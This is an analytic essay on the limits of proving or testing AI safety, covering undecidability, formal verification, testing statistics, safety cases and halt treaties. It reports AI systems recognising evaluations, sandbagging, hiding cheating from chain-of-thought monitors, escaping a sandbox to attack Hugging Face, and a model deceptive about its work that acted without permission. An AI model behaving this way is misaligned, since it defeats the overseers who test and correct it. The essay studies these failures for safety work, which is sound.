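The argument that safety can't be proved goes back to a result Alan Turing published in 1936. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing showed that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". If D is given its own text, it does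 the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about D and cannot exist.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to harm. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2021.) Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could determine, for every program and input, whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and run them in isolation from the outside world, so that they can't harm anyone.
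3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if and only if T stops.
5. Harm could therefore solve the halting problem by examining the new program. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so Harm can't exist.

The paper then assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as its input, and concludes that no procedure could reliably decide when to stop it.

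Rice's theorem generalises the point to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property. This applies to "never harms people" and even to something as simple as "accepts exactly one password". Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change couldn't work under such restrictions.

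### What the theorems rule out

These theorems are about a checker that has to be right about every program, so they don't prevent anyone from verifying a particular one, such as a program that finds the largest number in a list. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) likewise notes that an algorithm can still solve the halting problem for some inputs.

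A practical checker can use this by answering "don't know" and blocking the program when it can't find a proof. It will block some harmless programs but never let through one that violates the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal works this way, so the developer has to write software whose safety can be proved.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. At the time, no one had been able to prove that about 40 programs with only five internal states would never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof. The general problem is still undecidable, and some six-state programs remain unsolved. The example supports both sides because people can solve cases of an undecidable problem, but a small increase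 in complexity can make the next cases far harder.

People can also prove something useful about a system without analysing the AI inside it. Imagine an AI system that decides how far to open a dam's floodgate, with a small controller between the AI and the gate. The controller reduces any command above 10 per cent to 10 per cent. However intelligent the AI is, the controller will never tell the gate to open further, and the proof takes a few lines. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the proof is only about the controller. (Whether 10 per cent is the right limit in a storm is another matter.)

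The halting problem arises only for machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so one could in principle check them all. But a single kilobyte of memory has more than 10^2400 possible states, so checking them all is impractical.

The theorems do rule out a general method that could always determine correctly whether an AI system would do harm, however the system was built. More computing power wouldn't change that. A regulator who wants proof must therefore restrict how developers build their systems, and accept that some harmless systems will fail to qualify. If the most useful AI can't work within those restrictions, Alfonseca and colleagues are right that verification won't contain it. But the claim that it can't is a prediction about engineering, which their theorem doesn't establish.

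Roman Yampolskiy holds that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he claims that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it safe. He relies partly on the judgement of other researchers, including Ben Goertzel, who very much doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a practical system would stay close to its original goal. Goertzel also warns that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate under the conditions in which today's AI operates, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions.

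The absence of a proof also does not establish Yampolskiy's conclusion, since people control companies and guard dogs reasonably well without proof of how they will behave. But the lack of proof is a problem for anyone who wants near-certain success, because reasonably good control would not be enough.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Even a flawless proof shows only that a system meets its specification in the world that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. Rowhammer is one weakness of this kind, in which a program reads the same row of memory so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. If a proof about the software assumes that memory keeps whatever the software stores there, it remains mathematically valid but does not apply to a machine where this happens.

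They also show how quickly small errors in the model can weaken a guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The system should then meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error at each, that is only about 37 per cent. Raising it to 99.9 per cent would require reducing the chance of error to about one in a million per step. The proof doesn't establish the model's error rate, so someone has to estimate it.

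The specification can be wrong too. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could choose something easier to measure, but a measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a system is optimizing for it (Goodhart's law). A system that had to keep reported injuries below a limit could do so by discouraging people from reporting them. More capable systems are better at finding such solutions, so they need more accurate specifications.

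Critics conclude that the world is too complicated for any useful guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which gives a weaker guarantee but one that doesn't overstate what is known. They also argue that if AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to model it. This second reply is less convincing, because an AI system might have an accurate model that no human can understand. A guarantee also has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to predict only one that works.

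Their best reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Writing them down in a model at least lets regulators and the public challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a proof to an informal argument, but it doesn't make the assumptions true.

Proponents also defend more modest guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places or until a set date. There is already some evidence for this approach. Ammann cites a programme at DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. If a system might face situations outside the model, engineers can add a monitor that compares events with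 the model's predictions, and a simpler backup controller that takes over when the two diverge.

Such guarantees are useful because each can close off one route to disaster. But a DNA synthesiser that is blocked from making known pathogens gives no protection against unknown ones, or against a synthesiser without the safeguard. To close off every route, Tegmark and Omohundro would need global standards for all sufficiently powerful hardware, which is as much a political task as a mathematical one.

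### Cheaper proofs

The effort needed to write proofs has been one of the main obstacles to all these plans, and AI is reducing it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics* (Google DeepMind, 2024) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Engineer News (2026), a successor proved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. These success rates are low, at about 3 and 9 per cent, but a failed attempt does little damage when a computer rejects every invalid proof.

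In November 2026 DeepMind applied similar methods to the software that encrypts messages in Signal. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the work took four weeks, whereas expert teams have needed years for such work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives twenty years for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, and six for a verified compiler, though these figures are probably person-years. The AI agents verified the compiled program, which matters because errors often enter between a design and the code that runs. The four weeks understate the total effort, however, because DeepMind benefited from earlier verification work on Signal, according to Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, which also notes that DeepMind hasn't said how much it spent.

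The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in Lean. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description that people have to trust, and on assumptions about the most basic cryptographic components. A computer can check the proof, but only people can judge whether the trusted lines describe the processor correctly and specify the right kind of security.

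To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that both versions were insecure. The specification was therefore precise enough to expose those bugs, but it might still omit a danger that nobody had thought of. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, told Wired that he didn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, which he compared to letting it take an exam it had written. Ammann expects the same difficulty elsewhere, because as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will need to examine carefully.

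Signal was also an unusually suitable case. Cryptographers can state precisely what they want from it, for instance that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Nobody has stated as precisely what it would mean for an AI system never to take control from humanity. Signal's code is conventional software, too, whereas a large language model consists of billions of numbers set during training.

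Researchers can prove some safety properties of neural networks that control machines. One method is to find a quantity that keeps falling until the machine settles into a safe state, much as a ball in a bowl loses height until it rests at the bottom. AI can search for such a quantity, and a small program can check it, without anyone predicting the machine's exact path. But the method requires equations for how the machine moves, and nobody has such equations for the people who will talk to a chatbot or act on its advice.

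## How much confidence testing and argument can give

Developers can't prove that a large language model is safe, so they test it and argue from the results. Engineers working on aircraft and nuclear plants found decades ago that testing has a statistical limit. Advanced AI may also violate the assumptions behind the statistics.

### What a clean record shows

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. A tester who has seen no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

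At 95 per cent confidence, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and 3 million support a rate below one in a million. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials alone can't establish that. A system whose failure rate was exactly at the limit would still pass the test one time in twenty. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million trials to support a rate below one in a million.

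Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give it an even chance of running for another 1,000. To be that confident about the next billion hours, they would have to watch it for a billion hours. A tester could start with a more favourable opinion, but then most of the confidence would come from that opinion rather than from the test. In one of their examples, someone who wants to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million essentially has to believe it before the test begins.

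### Software that has to be almost perfect

Requirements of this severity are common. Civil aircraft are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

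Another 1993 paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculates how long testing software to this standard would take. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers should expect to run one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

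Engineers also fix the causes of failures, so they might be able to predict a system's future reliability from how fast it has improved. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. They fitted a trend to the fall in each program's failure rate as programmers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. For one program, the programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last of them would have taken about 340,000 years.

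Debugging improves a program more and more slowly because testing finds the bugs that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires running the repaired program for a long time.

Regulators responded by setting lower reliability targets for software or by replacing numerical targets with other requirements. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for British nuclear plants never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, a figure that about 30,000 failure-free trials could support. Such plants also rely on separate safety mechanisms. The certification guidelines for aircraft software abandoned numerical failure rates in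 favour of good practice and documentation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

Software can be extremely reliable. The Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. People knew this because they had run many copies for years. Someone deciding whether to switch on the first copy of a new system doesn't have that evidence.

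Engineers can also test some systems thoroughly enough in advance. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a day in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough for the aircraft standard. A flight-control computer gets ten or more inputs a second, so it doesn't qualify. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

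### What changes with advanced AI

Running enough trials is easier for a chatbot than for an aircraft, because a developer can run millions of short conversations automatically. But someone still has to judge the answers, and an AI agent that works on one task for days takes far longer to test. Even with unlimited trials, the 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble real use and the system behaves the same way in both.

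Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability in one setting is little evidence of its reliability in another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example. The company let some employees use a model trained for long-running tasks, and the model failed in ways that the pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring of the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. The response was sensible, but the episode shows how a model can pass all existing tests and still have faults that appear only in use.

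A developer's history of releasing models without a catastrophe gives only limited confidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini considered this kind of argument for software development methods, using Laplace's rule of succession. Under that rule, if ten models have been released without a catastrophe, the chance that the eleventh will cause one is 1 in 12, or about 8 per cent. A reader who knows something about the models will want a better estimate, but the rule favours the developer in one respect, because it assumes that the next model resembles the previous ones, while AI companies build each new model to do things that the last one couldn't.

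Unlike an aircraft's control software, an AI system may be able to detect when someone is testing it and behave better during the test. If it does, no number of tests that it recognises would reveal how it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and mistakes only one test in 1,000 for real use. Out of 3 million clean trials, only about 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use. The upper limit on its failure rate in use is therefore 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in a million. If it recognises every test, the trials put no upper limit on that rate.

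Models were already fairly good at telling tests from real use in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and real interactions and asked which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human comparison group. This shows that a model could tell the two apart when asked, but whether it would use that ability to deceive anyone needs separate evidence.

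The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company's proposed guidelines ask developers to track during training whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that would block further progress. A related worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. If a model sandbagged a test of dangerous abilities, developers could wrongly conclude that it lacks them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed sandbagging as a possible source of severe harm for which the company was still developing evaluations.

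Developers have hoped to get round this by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. If a model writes that it is probably being tested and should behave well, a monitor can flag the test result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model is more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat.

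Models' written reasoning often omits things that influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in multiple-choice questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Training can make this worse. When Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). Under OpenAI's new guidelines, automated graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, presumably for this reason. These experiments used early reasoning models, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. But they show that a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence than it looks,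 and that a developer can unintentionally weaken it further.

Finally, testers learn from failures as they happen, which works only if people can survive the worst one. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because the damage was limited, OpenAI could investigate, conclude that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and rebuild its research systems. Nobody could do the same after losing control for good, so developers have to test for milder or simulated versions of such a failure and hope that the real one would show the same signs.

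The requirement becomes even stricter as an AI system performs more tasks. If a system performs 10 million tasks, and each has a small chance of setting off a catastrophe, that chance must be below 1 in 10 billion to keep the total risk below 1 in 1,000. Establishing this by testing alone would take about 30 billion realistic trials with no failures.

Tests are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of internal tests. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pressed ahead on tasks without asking permission. Those results were a solid reason to withhold the model, but passing the same tests would have been a much weaker reason to think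 it safe.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When testing can't support a very low probability, people turn to theory, as physicists did when they calculated that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would not destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Such a figure is hard to use because the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much greater.

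Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument about it is sound. An expert who calculates the risk is really giving P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that matters for a decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1 per cent if it is. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost exactly one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000. The total is therefore about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. A better calculation that lowered the argument's figure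 to one in a trillion would make no practical difference to the total.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though an error can be fatal. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11 per cent of the statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying.

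"Probing the Improbable" estimates the probability that an argument is sound by dividing the argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. In an argument that an AI system is safe, the theory might be that behaviour in training predicts behaviour afterwards. The model might treat a set of tests as representative of use, and the calculation would be the code that scores the answers. If an assessor is 99 per cent sure of each part, given the parts before it, the whole argument has about a 97 per cent chance of being sound. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent when the argument is unsound, the overall risk is at least about 1 in 3,400.

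The least certain number in the formula is usually P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. For the collider, one can reasonably set it very low, because a flaw in the safety argument wouldn't be evidence that the Earth was in danger. People disagree far more about its value for AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is harmless by default might put it at 1 per cent, while MIRI's leaders would presumably put it near 90 per cent. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk is 1 in 100,000 on the first estimate and roughly 1 in 1,100 on the second. Two assessors could agree completely about the quality of a safety argument and still reach risks that differ by a factor of 90.

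Ord and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty about an argument could, in general, lower a risk estimate as easily as raise it. But if the argument puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt pushes the estimate up. Doubt also pulls very high estimates down, so the formula gives no special support to pessimists. Suppose an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of extinction, a reader thinks it 70 per cent likely to be sound, and the reader would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent. The reader's total should be about 72 per cent, which is lower but still appalling.

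Some reassurance is still possible, because a second argument that doesn't depend on the first reduces the chance that both are wrong. But near-certainty of success requires arguments that are very good and really separate. If the risk would be 1 per cent when an argument is flawed, claiming a total risk below one in a million requires the chance of a flaw to be below 1 in 10,000.

### What a safety case adds

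Companies in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries often have to present their reasons for thinking a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for the most capable AI models, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. How low the risk must be depends partly on the benefits. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases*, make a similar proposal for the UK's AI Security Institute and list open questions about how to write safety cases.

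A safety case begins with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting. The developer breaks it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes four such claims that Apollo Research, a safety evaluation organisation, is to assess at OpenAI:

- training did not reward models for subversion, that is, for covertly working against their developers;
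- demanding tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Laying the argument out in this way helps critics see which claims to challenge. If a model recognises tests, for example, the second claim needs other support. A set of encouraging results doesn't give critics this guidance, because nobody has committed to what the results are supposed to prove. A safety case can also show that a necessary claim has no evidence behind it, ideally before anyone runs the system.

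A safety case can't produce evidence that nobody has. It is also an argument that may be flawed, so Ord and colleagues' formula applies to it. Experts have to judge how likely a flaw is, and Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect such judgement to remain part of safety cases because people can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty. A very cautious assessor could assume that the system will fail whenever the case is unsound. To accept a claim that the risk is below one in a million, that assessor would have to be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that the case is sound. That much confidence isn't justified in a young field.

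In September 2026, OpenAI proposed making safety cases part of training its models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

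Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, contain the model, and monitor what it does. The Indian Express reports that the precautions include records an agent can't alter afterwards and an alert system that can automatically pause a run before harm occurs. Developers can cite these measures in a safety case. However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment inside or outside the company.

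Mowshowitz doubted that the proposal would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if fully implemented. OpenAI has since acted on part of it, announcing in November that it had introduced safety cases, required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and slowed its releases as a result.

OpenAI also agreed to let outsiders assess its models and safeguards, signing agreements with Apollo and three other organisations on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. This matters for confidence as well as for trust, because outside readers can't examine evidence that has been removed. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that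 the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Whether anyone understands the case

People used to have to understand their system to write a safety case for it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a finished safety case is no longer good evidence of that understanding, because companies are in a hurry and AI can now write material that looks coherent even if no one has understood it.

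They propose that the decision-maker should have to show sufficient understanding of the decision, how it is framed, the system in its surroundings, and the argument for its safety. The written basis for that understanding must be coherent, rest on evidence, and fit with what outsiders know or explain why it doesn't. Simplifications must be accurate enough for their purpose. For example, treating an AI agent as an untrustworthy employee might be accurate enough for deciding who reviews its work, but misleading about how fast it could act.

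The decision-maker then writes a personal statement and backs it up by explaining the material, reasoning with it, predicting what would happen in new circumstances, challenging it, and revising it when the evidence changes. In the statement, they must also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. An executive would fail if they could recite the conclusion but couldn't say which result would overturn it.

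Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. The danger was scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. They also applied the method to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, where there is much less to measure and far more at stake. Trying to justify the understanding led them to change the decision, the system and the safety argument, which is a point in the method's favour. But they played the roles themselves and never gave anyone their tests of understanding, so it is unclear whether the tests can distinguish real understanding from a convincing imitation.

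Their standard has no numerical pass mark, and understanding a case thoroughly doesn't make the system safe. It might make people more worried. They find that recognizing our inability to understand highly advanced AI may itself be useful, and a decision-maker who honestly concluded that we can't understand it would have a good reason to refuse permission.

### Several imperfect checks

No single check has to be perfect if a developer uses several that fail independently. Suppose a developer has three checks, each of which misses a dangerous system 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in a million. OpenAI describes layers of protection based on this idea, where if one layer fails, the others can prevent or limit harm. The approach works well for hardware. Engineers who give three computers separate power supplies and shield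 them from one another can reasonably expect that a burnt-out component in one will not affect the rest.

This calculation holds only if the checks fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of some event that defeats all three checks together. The chance of missing the dangerous system is then about 1 in 1,000, even if multiplying the three failure rates gives a much smaller number. Adding more checks with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

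Software engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that a vote among them would rarely be wrong. Butler and Finelli calculated the chance of failure for a system that runs once a second and has three versions, each failing once in a million inputs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100.

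In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. This is partly because different programmers make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs written quite separately tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others.

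Suppose that 90 per cent of cases are easy and two checks never miss them, while each check misses a tenth of the hard ones. Each check then misses 1 case in 100 overall. Both miss a hundredth of the hard cases, which is 1 in 1,000 of all cases. That is ten times the 1 in 10,000 that independence would suggest, even though neither check influences the other. For AI, the hard case is a capable system that is trying to hide something, which is difficult for every check and is also the case that matters most.

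The four claims that Apollo is assessing are not independent. The evidence that models have never attempted subversion during internal use comes largely from monitoring, so if a model can hide its reasoning from monitors, the third and fourth claims fail together. If it can also recognise tests, the second fails too. An assessor who multiplied the claims' separate probabilities of being wrong would therefore get a very low but largely meaningless figure.

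Testers also cannot easily discover such a dependence. Butler and Finelli imagined versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could run them for a century, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then estimate a joint failure rate several hundred times too low.

Extra checks are still worth having. The experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite found that several versions were more reliable than one, but by much less than if their failures were independent. Extra checks help most when they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will both miss what it omits, but cutting a network cable blocks that connection regardless of what the model is thinking. OpenAI now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has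 teams of its strongest models try to break out of the network it uses. The models' failure to escape is evidence that the barrier holds against them, but a more capable successor might find a way out.

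## Whether any overall plan, including a halt, comes close to certain success

Developers control only their own systems. Even if every safety case were sound, disaster could still follow if another company cut corners, a state cheated on an agreement, or a later generation grew careless. A strategy for transformative AI has to account for how people might behave as well as how AI systems might.

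### Steps and years

Suppose a strategy needs five things to go right. The leading states must sign an agreement and then keep it, inspectors must catch anyone who cheats, researchers must learn to control advanced systems, and whoever runs those systems must use them decently. If each has a 95 per cent chance and the five are independent, the strategy's chance of success is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent. For the strategy to have a 99.9 per cent chance, each would need about 99.98 per cent.

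Risks that recur every year build up in the same way. If a catastrophe has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, its chance of happening within a century is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10 per cent, and within a thousand years about 63 per cent. Keeping the risk for a century below 1 in 1,000 would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000.

This arithmetic is inaccurate when the steps are not independent. If a single problem, such as a lack of political will, caused every failure, all five steps would succeed 95 per cent of the time. If no two steps ever failed together, all five would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Shared causes of failure therefore help a strategy that needs every step to succeed, though they hurt a developer who relies on backup checks. But they can't make the strategy more likely to succeed than its weakest step.

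A fallback that has an even chance of working if the five-step plan fails raises the overall chance of success from 77 to about 89 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues include fallbacks in their estimates, because they treat any one of four safeguards as enough for survival. An estimate of this kind is too pessimistic if it omits a route to survival, such as a lasting balance among many rival AI systems.

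Yearly risk can also change over time. Suppose the hazard rate (the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened before) is 1 per cent in the first year of advanced AI and halves every year after that. The total risk would never exceed about 2 per cent, whereas a constant rate of 1 per cent would bring it to 63 per cent within a century.

Researchers disagree about whether the danger would fade after transformative AI arrives. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues insist on considering failures of alignment (keeping an AI system's goals in line with human intentions) over thousands of years. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a system that starts out aligned may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that aren't. They also fear complacency like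 that of states, which have come to behave as if nuclear deterrence will work forever because it has worked so far.

Even solving alignment would not be enough, because a terrorist could have an AI system that faithfully pursues his aims. For the hazard rate to approach zero, some arrangement has to keep dangerous systems away from reckless and malicious people without becoming tyrannical or collapsing. Perhaps advanced AI would make such an arrangement much easier to maintain, and success would then depend on the first few decades. If not, each generation would have to succeed at maintaining it again.

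### A verified halt

MIRI wants to postpone the danger until researchers know how to deal with it. Its draft treaty of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations. Several developers had already exceeded this limit. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025, took four or five times as many operations. People could keep using existing models.

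The treaty depends on controlling computer chips, because training on this scale takes thousands of specialised ones and few companies can make them. Intelligence agencies and police would use supply records, electricity consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to find existing chips, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At roughly 10^15 useful operations a second each, 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a forbidden run. Inside the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the owners were training new models or only running old ones. They would need physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could do some of the checking.

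Counting chips isn't enough to sustain a halt, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, someone could match today's 10^24-operation training run with about 4 × 10^21 operations, too few to require monitoring under their draft treaty. The draft therefore bans some research too. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so inspectors could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but don't believe a halt could last otherwise.

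Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty could fail in several ways. A single discovery could undermine it with little warning. By one estimate, for example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computing power. States could also refuse to join, or join and run a secret project. Scher and colleagues say it is hard to predict how well their measures would prevent this, and that world leaders might have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves. Rendall and colleagues are more pessimistic because they expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

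The length of the halt also matters. Researchers at MIRI think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want a treaty that could last for decades. Suppose a treaty has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year and the research takes 20 years. The chance that the treaty lasts long enough is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. If the risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent after a completed halt and 50 per cent after a collapse, the total risk is about 17 per cent. On these invented figures, the treaty is much better than a 50 per cent risk but still far from safe. Even if a completed halt removed all the danger, the total risk would be below 1 in 1,000 only if the chance of a collapse at any time in those 20 years were below 1 in 500.

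### Going on with development

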